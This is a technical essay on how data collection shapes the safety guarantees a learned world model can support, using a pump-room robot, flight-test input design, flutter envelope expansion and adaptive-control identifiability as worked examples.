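# Designing data collection so that learned world models support trustworthy safety guarantees

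## World models, data and safety claims: the background

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. It can be written by hand, like a physics simulator of a robot arm, or learned from data, like a neural network that takes a camera image and a steering command and outputs the next camera image. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on them before acting.

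*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of world models by how their predictions influence decisions. A planner can query the model during operation to compare candidate actions. A learning algorithm can train a controller on experience that the model generates. An engineer can also test a finished controller in the model before using it on the real system. This last use suggests a way to guarantee safety, which is to compute how often the controller causes harm in the model and deploy the controller if that rate is low enough.

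That number is only as reliable as the model's predictions for the actions the controller will take. A learned model predicts well in situations covered by its training data, and a person or program chose the actions that produced those data. That choice, often made for convenience or out of caution, determines which guarantees the model can later support.

### A robot and a valve it has never opened

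An inspection robot works in a pump room. Its state is its position, the pressure in the line and whether the floor has flooded. At each step it can drive to the next station, read a gauge or open a relief valve. A transition consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that followed. A table of probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ describes the environment, where each entry is the chance that state $s'$ follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. The world model $\hat T$ is an estimate of $T$ fitted to a log of transitions.

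The exploration policy is the rule that chose the actions recorded in the log. Here the operators wrote a patrol routine that drives and reads gauges, and they forbade using the valve because nobody was sure what it does. After a year, the log contains a million transitions, none of which involves opening the valve.

Real robots can rarely measure their full state. They get camera images and sensor readings, and a world model has to build an internal state from the history of those observations. The arguments below still apply if we treat the whole history as the state, but there are far more histories than states, so the data cover them more thinly.

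### What a safety claim has to state

A safety claim puts an upper bound on the probability of harm for specified policies, under specified assumptions and at a specified confidence level. For the robot, the claim might be that, with 95% confidence, a 100-step patrol under policy $\pi$ has less than a 1% probability of flooding the room, provided that the plumbing does not change.

The specification defines what counts as harm, which here is a flood within 100 steps. A safety claim about floods does not bound the risk of scalding a technician, and even with a perfect world model, a planner can select harmful actions if the hazard is missing from the objective it optimises. The claim must also specify which policies it covers. Covering every policy that a planner might later produce is a much stronger claim than covering a single patrol that the operators wrote down in advance.

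People easily confuse the 1% with the 95%. The 1% means that fewer than one in a hundred patrols ends in a flood. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is across different logs. If the operators repeated the year of data gathering many times and applied the same procedure to each log, it would produce a false claim in at most 5% of the repetitions. Learning theory also uses two such numbers. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) explains that an algorithm is "probably approximately correct" if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one.

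The assumptions are everything the claim depends on that the log does not support. Some concern the valve. Others apply to actions the robot has taken thousands of times: the pipes do not corrode, the gauges are accurate, and the recorded state includes everything that matters. Wang and colleagues treat a safety claim as incomplete if it omits its operating assumptions or its test distribution, and proposals for guaranteed safe AI likewise make the specification and the world model explicit parts of the certificate.

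### Why an untried action needs an assumption

Two environments, A and B, have identical transition probabilities for every action except opening a valve. In A, the valve releases pressure into a drain and nothing else happens. In B, the pipe behind the valve has rusted through, so opening the valve floods the room every time.

Let $\beta$ be the exploration policy and $\rho$ the distribution of starting states. The probability of obtaining a particular log of $n$ transitions is

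$$P(\text{log}) = \rho(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{n} \beta(a_t \mid \text{log so far})\; T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Since $\beta$ never opens the valve, every factor $T$ in this product is for some other action, and A and B agree on all other actions. Every possible log therefore has the same probability in A as in B for any $n$, so more patrols under $\beta$ cannot help tell A and B apart.

Any procedure that uses only the log, whether it is a statistical test, a neural network or a panel of human experts, can either certify that opening the valve floods the room with probability below 1% or decline to. If it certifies with probability $q$ when the robot is in A, it also certifies with probability $q$ in B, where the certificate is false. A procedure with 95% confidence may issue false certificates at most 5% of the time, so $q$ is at most 5%. Such a procedure must therefore decline at least 95% of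 the time even in A, where the valve is harmless.

Versions of this argument recur throughout the theory of learning from fixed datasets. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives the simplest version, which is that if the data never cover some state, they do not determine the value of any policy that reaches it with nonzero probability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) gives an example in which a learning algorithm, even with infinite data, heads for a state whose actions are missing from the data, although an equally good and fully covered path was available. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how small the gap can be, by constructing a dataset with plentiful samples of every state-action pair except the two that determine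 which policy is best.

Control theorists express this in terms of sets of systems. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) starts from a class of systems assumed to contain the true one and keeps those that could have generated the data. The data establish a property only if every remaining system has it. For the robot, A and B both remain, so the log does not establish that the valve is safe. *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (2026) adds prior knowledge as constraints on the system's equations and also considers a weaker condition, that at least one remaining system has the property. This condition does not certify that the true system has the property, but checking it helps in planning experiments. Further experiments are pointless if no remaining system is safe, but if only some are, another experiment may show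 whether the true system is one of them.

A claim about the valve therefore needs an assumption that rules out B. It could come from known physics, for example that the pump cannot exceed 4 bar and an inspector has certified the pipe for 10. It could also be an assumption that the flow changes smoothly as the valve turns. Suppose the robot has once turned the valve by 5 degrees and the flow barely rose. If the flow changes by at most some constant $L$ per degree, a turn of 10 degrees is also safe. But $L$ does not come from the log, and the smoothness assumption tends to be least reliable where harm occurs, because in ruptures and collisions a small change in action has a large effect.

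Even without data on what happens when the valve opens, a neural network outputs a prediction that looks like any other. This prediction comes from the architecture and the training procedure, so it is also an assumption about the valve, but an unwritten one.

### From one-step errors to the probability of harm

For actions that the log does contain, the simulation lemma bounds how far off the model's estimate of harm can be, given its errors on single transitions. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002.

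Let $p$ be the true probability that policy $\pi$ causes a flood within $H$ steps, and let $\hat p$ be the same probability computed in the model. Let $e(s,a)$ be the total variation distance between the true next-state distribution $T(\cdot\mid s,a)$ and the model's prediction $\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)$. This distance is half the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the true and predicted probabilities. The state records whether a flood has occurred, so the final state is enough to determine whether there was harm.

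Imagine a series of hybrid runs. In run $k$ the real environment produces the first $k$ transitions and the model produces the remaining $H-k$. Run 0 takes place entirely in the model and run $H$ entirely in reality. Write $q_k$ for the probability of a flood in run $k$, so that $q_0=\hat p$ and $q_H=p$. Runs $k-1$ and $k$ differ in a single transition, the $k$-th. Before it, both follow reality, so the state and action at step $k$ are those that $\pi$ meets in the real pump room. After it, both follow the model, so the chance of a flood from any given next state is the same number between 0 and 1 in each. Changing the distribution of one next state can shift the average of such a number by at most $e(s_k,a_k)$. Hence $|q_k-q_{k-1}|$ is at most the expected value of $e(s_k,a_k)$, and adding up the $H$ differences gives

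$$|p-\hat p| \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\big[e(s_k,a_k)\big].$$

The error in the predicted probability of harm is at most the sum, over steps, of the expected one-step error. This expectation is taken over the states and actions that the policy being judged visits in reality, not those the exploration policy visits.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contains a step-by-step lemma of this kind for total reward. Many texts instead use discounted reward, for which the error grows with the square of the effective horizon, because one wrong step can reduce the reward at every later step. The bound above grows only linearly because a flood is counted once.

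The bound can be tighter still if the one-step error is small everywhere. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tracks how much the real and predicted distributions overlap. If no state-action pair has an error above 0.001, each step preserves at least 99.9% of the overlap. After 100 steps, at least about 90.5% remains, so the error in $\hat p$ is at most about 0.095, compared with 0.1 from summing the one-step errors. If the one-step limit is 0.01, the bound is about 0.63 instead of 1.

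This refinement needs an upper bound on the error at every state and action, but engineers usually have only an average. With averages, the plain sum of the per-step errors can be exact. Suppose each patrol crosses one bad pipe joint, at a step drawn uniformly from 1 to 100, and the joint always bursts while the model always predicts that it holds. The expected error at each step is only 0.01, but over 100 steps the errors add up to 1, which is exactly the difference between the true chance of a flood (1) and the model's prediction (0).

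### Coverage

Coverage is how well the gathered data represent the states and actions that a safety claim is about. To put a number on it, let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of the judged policy's steps that fall on the pair $(s,a)$, and $\nu(s,a)$ the share of the data that does. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them,

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this ratio to carry guarantees from the data over to the policy. If $\bar e$ is the model's average one-step error on the data distribution, its average error along the policy's path is at most $C\bar e$, and the simulation lemma becomes

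$$|p-\hat p|\;\le\; H\,C\,\bar e.$$

If the average error is 0.001 and each patrol lasts 100 steps, the bound with $C=1$ is 0.1, so a predicted flood risk of 0.2% means a true risk of at most 10.2%. With $C=10$ the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 with $C=10$ requires an average error of 0.00001.

A coefficient of 10 arises easily, for example if the new patrol opens the valve once in 100 steps and the log contains one opening per 1,000. The coefficient is never below 1, since both sets of shares add up to one, and it equals 1 only if the data match the judged policy exactly. For the robot's actual log, any policy that opens the valve has an infinite coefficient. Steier notes that consistent policy improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, which agrees with the two-environments argument.

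A large coefficient makes the bound useless, but it doesn't mean the policy is dangerous. The coefficient allows for the worst case, in which the model's errors are concentrated in the states the policy visits more often than the data did. An empty corridor, for example, may be easy to predict even if it is missing from the log. But a guarantee requires an argument that the missing states are easy to predict, and that argument can't come from the coefficient.

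Another difficulty is that $\bar e$ cannot be observed directly, because each transition shows only one next state, not the distribution it came from. Ross and Bagnell therefore also state their guarantee in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which maximum-likelihood training reduces. The conversion involves a square root, so the divergence must be much smaller than the error it guarantees. To guarantee an average total variation error of 0.001 by this route, the average divergence has to be at most 0.000002.

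### What a planner does to a model's errors

The policies discussed so far were fixed in advance. When a planner uses the model to choose a policy, the choice also depends on the model's errors. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a true flood risk of 10%. The model predicts the risk correctly for 999 of them and predicts zero for the other. Its average error is only 0.0001, but the planner picks the plan with the wrong prediction because that plan appears safest.

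Ross and Bagnell use their bound to explain the same effect. If the exploration policy rarely visits some region, the model may badly underestimate the costs there, and a policy optimised in the model then moves towards that region. Since nobody knows in advance which policy the planner will return, the guarantee has to use the largest coverage coefficient of any policy it could return. With a single round of data collection, the best option is often to sample all states and actions evenly, but the coefficient can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000, so a 100-step bound of 0.1 needs an average error of one in ten million.

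Recent experiments show that further search can lower a plan's predicted cost while making the plan less likely to succeed. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied the cross-entropy method, a planner that repeatedly samples action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost and samples again near them. They executed the current plan after every round in a task where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as random guessing.

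Keeping each action within the range of the training data helped only partly. On a cube-moving task, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and clipping the actions did not change that figure, because the failures came from unusual sequences of ordinary actions. Checking that each action looks familiar therefore can't replace coverage in the training data. In the two-room task, the failing plans exploited a recording error in the released data, where position labels disagreed with the video frames. The losses varied across the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier, and the other six lost at most 8%.

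High accuracy on held-out data does not show that a world model will plan well, since the exploration policy collected those data too. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one world model. For nearby goals, planning success rose from 78% to 94% as one-step error fell. For distant goals under a 50-step budget, the least accurate version succeeded 54% of the time and the most accurate 20%. The versions may also have differed in how much history they used, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, ran a more controlled test on a block-pushing task. Across fifteen checkpoints, the correlation between one-step error and planning success was −0.01.

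In their experiment, it did matter where the data lay. The original model's planner succeeded 80% of the time from starting positions that were rare in the training data and 100% from common ones. Resampling the existing data to raise the share of rare positions from 27% to 44% did not detectably improve planning, which is not very surprising because resampling only repeats existing transitions.

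*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. It proves that, on any sufficiently rich set of policies in a finite environment, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The theorem does not show that the reversal is large or that a planner will find it. There is a planning horizon that is safe from large reversals, and it shrinks as the model's worst one-step error grows.

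The natural remedy is to collect data from the states the planner visits. Ross and Bagnell repeatedly fit a model, plan in it and run the resulting policy in the real system. Half of each new batch of data comes from that policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, so their guarantee no longer depends on the mismatch between the data and the learned policy. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) similarly retrains a model on the trajectories its planner produces.

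Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, train the data-gathering policy to visit places where the model errs most. They compared this method with a baseline that gathers data by pursuing reward, giving each a million real steps and then training new controllers purely in the learned simulators. Controllers from the error-seeking method came close to the best possible real performance in all four tasks, while those from the baseline failed in three. The two methods also used different training losses, so the difference in data may not explain the whole gap.

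This remedy is awkward in the pump room because correcting the model in the states the planner reaches means carrying out the planner's proposed actions, including letting the robot open the valve if the planner proposes it.

### Missing knowledge and plain chance

Whether opening the valve is worth the risk depends on whether the uncertainty about its effects is epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so collecting more can remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, which more data cannot remove.

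Suppose the operators do allow openings, and the valve sticks about once in 50 openings. Before the first opening, they know only that the rate is somewhere between 0 and 1. This uncertainty about the rate is epistemic, and it belongs in the confidence and assumptions of the safety claim. In small problems, confidence bounds computed from the number of visits to each state and action show how epistemic uncertainty shrinks. After 5,000 openings, the operators know the rate is close to 2%, but they still cannot tell whether the next opening will stick. The claim's harm probability should include this remaining uncertainty, which is aleatoric.

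A single predicted probability doesn't distinguish randomness in the system from a lack of data. If the model predicts a 50% chance of a flood, the valve may behave randomly, in which case nobody should touch it. Or the model may have had no relevant data, in which case one supervised test with the pump turned down could be very informative.

The usual training loss does not isolate a model's error. Dann and colleagues split the expected loss of a probabilistic model into the divergence between model and environment, which measures the model's error, and the entropy of the environment, which measures the environment's own randomness and is normally unknown. A high loss can therefore come from a bad model or from a perfect model of a noisy environment. A robot that gathered data wherever its predictions failed most often would end up watching television static and learn nothing about objects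 it could learn to predict, such as a valve.

Many systems estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models on the same log and measuring how much they disagree. Wang and colleagues cite work in which uncertainty estimates for models learned from fixed datasets were unreliable enough to impair performance. They add that estimates can be accurate on average but wrong for the plans a planner selects. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that opening the valve is safe, because five networks fitted to the same year of patrols may all predict that it is harmless when the data include no transition in which the valve opened.

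## Flight tests: choosing inputs that make a model precise

The pump-room operators logged whatever their patrol routine produced. Flight-test engineers instead decide which quantities a model of the aircraft needs, then calculate control movements that will make those quantities easy to estimate.

The world model here is a set of equations of motion. The state includes the aircraft's speed, its rotation rates and its angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The actions are deflections of the control surfaces. The elevator pitches the nose up and down, the ailerons roll the aircraft, and the rudder turns the nose sideways. The form of the equations comes from physics, but they contain unknown coefficients, such as how strongly the aircraft pitches for each degree of elevator deflection.

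### How much an experiment can tell

Optimal design means choosing an experiment that minimizes some summary of the estimation error. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (Pronzato, 2008) introduces it with the example of weighing eight objects on a two-pan balance whose readings have random errors of variance $\sigma^2$. Weighing the objects one at a time takes eight weighings and estimates each weight with variance $\sigma^2$. If all eight objects are instead on the balance every time, arranged so that any two share a pan in exactly half the weighings, every reading carries information about every object, and eight weighings estimate each weight with variance $\sigma^2/8$. Matching that precision one object at a time would take 64 weighings.

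The general setting is linear regression. An engineer chooses settings $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and obtains readings

$$y_i = f(x_i)^\top\theta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $f(x)$ is a known list of $m$ numbers computed from the setting, $\theta$ holds the $m$ unknown parameters and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$. For normally distributed errors, the Fisher information matrix is

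$$M=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\,f(x_i)^\top ,$$

and the least-squares estimate of $\theta$ has covariance matrix $M^{-1}$. The readings don't appear in $M$, so the engineer can calculate the precision of an experiment before running it.

If some combination of parameters never affects a reading, $M$ has an eigenvalue of zero and no inverse. The unopened valve is a case of this. (Adaptive control needs a long-run version of the same requirement, called persistent excitation.)

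Usually no design makes every parameter as precise as possible at once, so the engineer has to pick a summary of $M^{-1}$ to minimise. Four are standard:

| Criterion | Quantity to minimise | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | trace of $M^{-1}$ | sum of the variances of the parameter estimates |
| D | determinant of $M^{-1}$ | volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the estimate |
| E | largest eigenvalue of $M^{-1}$ | longest axis of that ellipsoid, the worst-estimated direction |
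| G | $\max_x f(x)^\top M^{-1} f(x)$ | worst variance of the predicted response over a chosen region |

The G-criterion, which minimizes the worst prediction variance over a range of inputs, most closely matches a safety claim. A claim that the load on a wing stays below its limit throughout a range of speeds is false if it fails at any one speed. If the engineer knows the worst prediction variance over that range, a single margin of a few standard deviations covers every speed in it, though the margin must be somewhat wider to hold at all speeds simultaneously than at one speed. Reducing parameter errors helps only if it improves the predictions.

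### The equivalence theorem and a straight line

The D-criterion concerns parameters and the G-criterion concerns predictions, but Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the same designs are best for both. Their theorem describes a design by the share of measurements at each setting and ignores the rounding needed to get whole numbers. Define the scaled prediction variance

$$d(x)=\frac{N}{\sigma^2}\, f(x)^\top M^{-1} f(x).$$

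A design is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal, and exactly when the largest value of $d(x)$ over the region equals $m$, the number of parameters.

The average of $d(x)$ over the measurements in any design is $m$, so its maximum is at least $m$, and $N$ measurements can never bring the worst prediction variance below $m\sigma^2/N$. Moving a small share of the measurements to a setting $x$ changes the logarithm of the determinant of $M$ at the rate $d(x)-m$. At a D-optimal design no such move can increase the determinant, so $d(x)$ is at most $m$ everywhere. Conversely, any design with $d(x)$ at most $m$ everywhere is D-optimal, because the log-determinant is a concave function.

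Take a response that is a straight line in $x$, for $x$ between −1 and 1, and a budget of 100 measurements. There are two parameters, the intercept and the slope, so the lowest possible worst-case variance is $0.02\sigma^2$. Placing 50 measurements at each end gives a prediction variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{x^2}{100}\right),$$

which reaches $0.02\sigma^2$ at the ends and is therefore optimal. If the engineer instead places 50 measurements at −0.1 and 50 at 0.1, the variance becomes $\sigma^2(0.01+x^2)$, and the worst value is $1.01\sigma^2$. The same number of measurements gives a worst variance fifty times as large. Data from a pilot who makes only tiny movements resemble the ±0.1 design, with precise predictions near the centre and poor ones at the edges.

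In the pump room, the model was a table with a separate entry for each action, so data on driving could not be used to predict anything about the valve. Here, the straight-line assumption lets the engineer use measurements at the two ends to make a precise prediction at $x=0$, where there are no measurements.

### When the assumed form is wrong

Suppose the true response contains an extra curved term, $c(1-x^2)$. This term is zero at both ends, so the data are equally likely whatever the value of $c$, as with environments A and B. At $x=0$ the straight-line calculation gives a standard deviation of $0.1\sigma$. If $c=\sigma$, the prediction there is wrong by $\sigma$, ten times that standard deviation.

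The engineer can guard against this particular mistake with little loss of precision. With 40 measurements at each end and 20 in the middle, the worst variance under the straight-line model rises only from $0.02\sigma^2$ to $0.0225\sigma^2$. The engineer can then compare the average reading in the middle with the average at the ends. That difference has a standard deviation of $0.25\sigma$, so a bend of size $\sigma$ would shift it by four standard deviations. But a term proportional to $x^3-x$ is zero at all three settings and would still go undetected. Extra settings let the engineer make a weaker assumption about the form, but a guarantee still has to include that assumption.

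Pronzato gives the example of estimating four parameters of a drug's movement through the body from eight blood samples. A conventional schedule takes the samples at eight different times. The D-optimal schedule takes two samples at each of 1, 10, 74 and 720 minutes, and it gives much more precise estimates. But with only four distinct times for four parameters, the samples cannot be used to test whether the model is right.

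If engineers can name two rival forms for a model, they can fit both, take the next measurement where the predictions differ most, and repeat. This assumes that one of the rivals is correct. Pronzato calls optimal design "of very delicate use" for flexible models such as neural networks, because optimal designs tend to repeat the same few settings and so miss modelling errors. Models without a fixed form need observations spread over the whole region. Most learned world models are neural networks, so the savings in the straight-line example do not automatically carry over to them.

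### Designing inputs for a real aircraft

An aircraft's response depends on earlier control movements and on the unknown coefficients. Unlike with the balance, the information matrix therefore depends on those coefficients, so the best input depends on the values the test is meant to estimate. One remedy is to update the input as the estimates improve. In *Adaptive input design for LTI systems*, Huang, Hjalmarsson and Gerencsér (2013) prove that, for a class of stable linear systems, this eventually gives the same accuracy as an input designed with perfect knowledge of the system.

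Eugene Morelli, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, has designed inputs for several test aircraft. In *Flight Test Validation of Optimal Input Design and Comparison to Conventional Inputs* (1997), he notes the paradox that a very good prior model leads to very good inputs but also makes the experiment less necessary. For tests on an F-18 fighter, a computer searched through square-wave inputs for the one with the smallest A-criterion, within limits on how far the controls and the aircraft could move. The F-18 flew this input and a conventional series of pulses one straight after the other, for 24 seconds each. The standard errors were on average 20% lower with the optimised input than with the conventional one, even though the coefficients in the prior model were off by an average of 24%.

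In a 26-second pitch test the reduction was 72%, but here Morelli also allowed the optimised input a larger amplitude, 4 degrees instead of 3. The coefficient that links angle of attack to pitching was −4.54 with the conventional pulses and −2.20 with the optimised input. The standard errors were 0.08 and 0.01, so the estimates lie about 29 combined standard errors apart, and at least one of the standard errors must be far too small. Morelli calculated them on the assumption that the model's form was right, and left out a usual correction for patterns in the residuals. He then tested both models on a separate manoeuvre, and the model from the optimised input predicted it better, which is stronger evidence than either standard error.

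A later method relies less on a prior model. Morelli, in *Flight Test Maneuvers for Efficient Aerodynamic Modeling*, describes multisine inputs, in which each control surface follows a sum of sine waves. For a manoeuvre of length $T$, surface $j$ moves by

$$u_j(t)=\sum_{k\in K_j} A_k \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{T}+\varphi_k\right),$$

where $K_j$ lists the frequencies that belong to that surface, $A_k$ sets the strength of each wave and $\varphi_k$ its phase.

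No two control surfaces move at the same frequency. In a 10-second design for the T-2, a 5.5% scale model of a jet airliner, the elevator moves at frequencies from 0.3 to 2.1 Hz, in steps of 0.3 Hz. The rudder starts at 0.2 Hz and the ailerons at 0.4 Hz, with the same steps. Each surface covers a wide band because the engineers don't know exactly which frequencies the aircraft responds to most. Over the whole manoeuvre, the movements of any two surfaces are uncorrelated, so the engineers can estimate each surface's effect separately, as with the weights on the balance. If the elevator and rudder always moved together, the data would determine only their combined effect.

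With random phases, the peaks of many waves sometimes coincide and push the aircraft away from the condition under test, so a computer searches for phases that give low peaks for the same input energy. In the T-2 design, the control surfaces move by only a degree or two, and the aircraft shakes roughly as it would in light to moderate turbulence.

All the surfaces move at once, so a single short manoeuvre excites pitch, roll and yaw together. No pilot could make these movements by hand, so the pilot brings the aircraft to the chosen condition and pulls a trigger, and the flight computer adds the multisines to the pilot's commands. Corrections by the pilot and the automatic controls make the surfaces' movements somewhat correlated again, but Morelli found that low correlation is good enough.

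One T-2 flight measured the effect of the flaps. The aircraft started in its landing configuration with the flaps fully extended, then slowly retracted them over about 15 seconds while multisines moved the elevator, rudder and ailerons. Ten of the fourteen coefficients for forward, vertical and pitching motion had estimated errors below 10%. The elevator's effect on pitching was −1.648 ± 0.040, an error of about 2.4%, and the flaps' effect was −0.039 ± 0.008, an error of about 20%. The flap estimate has the smaller absolute error, but its percentage error is larger because the effect itself is tiny. In another flight, a single 40-second manoeuvre moved all 16 of the aircraft's control surfaces independently, with four frequencies for each.

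Small movements keep the aircraft close to one flight condition, where a linear model is adequate, but the resulting coefficients may be wrong at other conditions. To cover a wider range, Morelli kept the multisines running while the pilot slowly raised the angle of attack until the aircraft stalled, and then recovered. Simmons, Morelli and colleagues (2022), in *Aero-Propulsive Modeling for eVTOL Aircraft Using Wind Tunnel Testing with Multisine Inputs*, combined the two kinds of design in a wind tunnel. They chose the slowly changing conditions to minimise the average prediction variance, and used multisines for the control surfaces and propellers.

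### Widening the flight envelope

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which an aircraft may fly. Test teams widen it in steps, using data from each condition to decide whether to try the next. NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft built for quiet supersonic flight, is a recent example. Fifteen test flights had taken it up to Mach 0.95 at 43,000 feet, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). Its first supersonic flight, in early June 2026, reached only Mach 1.1, according to Ryan's *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight* (2026). It reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet on June 12, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). Roboticists have built algorithms that expand a certified safe set in a similar way.

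One reason for the small steps is flutter, an unstable vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into the bending and twisting of a structure, often until it breaks. Below the flutter speed, vibrations die away at a rate called the damping. Flutter begins when the damping of some vibration falls to zero.

*A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes the usual procedure. The pilot holds a steady speed while a device shakes the structure across a range of frequencies, and engineers estimate the frequency and damping of each vibration from the response. They then extrapolate the damping to the next speed and decide whether to continue. Clearing the basic envelope of the F-14 fighter took 489 of these frequency sweeps.

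A successful test supports the claim that the vibrations it excited die away at the tested speed, altitude and load. Even this depends on shaking the structure hard enough, so flying at a speed without flutter is weak evidence that the speed is safe. In one test from the 1950s, a crew checked a tail fin with rudder pulses and saw no flutter, but small rocket charges later set off flutter in the same fin at a speed 5 knots lower. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* (Stringham and Lenk, 1958) also reports flutter at a speed below one that the aircraft had already flown.

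Engineers have no data yet for the next speed, so the decision to go there rests on an assumption about how damping changes. Sometimes damping falls gradually and extrapolation works. Kehoe describes an F-16 carrying missiles and fuel tanks for which a straight line through the damping data closely predicted where the instability began. But damping can also drop from safe to unstable within a few knots, and Kehoe doubts that current methods would give enough warning. Accelerating between test points is the most dangerous part of the test, because engineers are then watching raw sensor traces without a full analysis.

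*Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compares predictions with a measured flutter speed, which is rarely available. NASA mounted a small test wing, 18 inches in span, on an F-15 and flew it at increasing speeds until flutter destroyed it at about 460 knots (equivalent airspeed, which adjusts for air density). The measured damping showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots, roughly three quarters of the flutter speed. Four methods that extrapolated from the flight data gave scattered and sometimes invalid predictions below 350 knots, but converged on the correct flutter speed above it. Poor excitation partly explains the poor predictions at lower speeds, since only 15 of the 21 test points shook the wing's bending motion well enough to estimate its damping.

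A fifth method combined the data with a theoretical model of the wing. It widened the model's uncertainty until the range of predicted responses included the measured ones, then calculated the lowest speed at which any model in that range predicted flutter. This gave a cautious estimate from the first test point onwards. At the Mach number closest to the real failure, it predicted flutter at 852 feet per second; the true value was 871. Its estimates were also slightly low at five lower Mach numbers, but the "true" speeds there came from modelling, so the agreement is weaker evidence. The estimates can be relied on to be cautious only if the real wing lies within the widened range. Lind suggests relying on the method at low speeds and giving more weight to the flight data as the aircraft approaches the predicted limit.

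Test teams also leave a margin to allow for some error in the extrapolation. Tech Briefs describes a traditional practice of setting the edge of the envelope with a 15% margin where damping trends suggest flutter may be near. This margin cannot make up for a vibration the test never excited. A clearance for one load also doesn't carry over to another. Kehoe notes that certain combinations of external stores cause sustained oscillations on the F-16, F-18 and F-111, so a wing that is safe when bare needs new tests once it carries tanks or missiles.

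## Adaptive controllers: what goes wrong when the data carry too little information

Flight-test engineers design an input, fly it, and then fit the model. An adaptive controller does all three at once. It estimates a system's unknown parameters from the measurements it uses to control that system, and adjusts itself as the estimates change. Its control policy is therefore also its exploration policy. A good controller holds the system steady, which tends to leave little information in the data that the next adjustment relies on.

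### Persistent excitation

Suppose each new measurement equals $\theta^\top\varphi_t$ plus noise. Here $\theta$ holds the unknown parameters, and the regressor $\varphi_t$ holds the known quantities they multiply, such as recent outputs and inputs. The regressors are persistently exciting if there is a window length $N$ and a number $\alpha>0$ such that

$$\sum_{t=s}^{s+N-1}\varphi_t\varphi_t^\top \succeq \alpha I \quad\text{for every starting time } s.$$

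In other words, for every unit vector $v$, the squares of $v^\top\varphi_t$ add up to at least $\alpha$ in every window, so no combination of parameters goes more than $N$ steps without affecting the measurements. Dividing the sum by the noise variance gives the Fisher information of one window.

Control theorists grade input signals by how many parameters they can separate. A signal $u$ is persistently exciting of order $d$ if the vectors $(u_t,u_{t-1},\dots,u_{t-d+1})$ satisfy the condition above. A constant has order 1, because $u_t-u_{t-1}$ is always zero. A sine wave has order 2, because $u_t-2\cos(\omega)\,u_{t-1}+u_{t-2}$ is always zero. A multisine with $k$ frequencies generally has order $2k$, and white noise has every order. A single pulse has no order of excitation, however large it is, because later windows contain only zeros.

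### How feedback makes a system unidentifiable

Take the system

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t,$$

which grows by 20% per step if left alone. A controller applies $u_t=-0.7x_t$, and the state then halves at every step. An engineer who doesn't know the coefficients fits a model $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t$ to a long log of this. The input is always $-0.7$ times the state, so the log only establishes that

$$a-0.7\,b=0.5.$$

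The true values, $a=1.2$ and $b=1$, satisfy this. So do $a=0.85$ and $b=0.5$, and that wrong model fits every transition perfectly.

Now the engineer considers a gentler controller, $u_t=-0.1x_t$. The wrong model predicts that the state shrinks by a factor of 0.80 per step. The state actually grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times its starting size.

Every regressor $(x_t,u_t)$ in this log is a multiple of $(1,-0.7)$, so the smallest eigenvalue of the summed matrix is zero however long the log is. Random disturbances to the state don't help, because the input is still $-0.7$ times the state. Held-out data from the same controller wouldn't expose the error either. The log may cover every value of $x$ well, but it contains none of the pairs $(x,-0.1x)$ that the new controller would produce, except at $x=0$.

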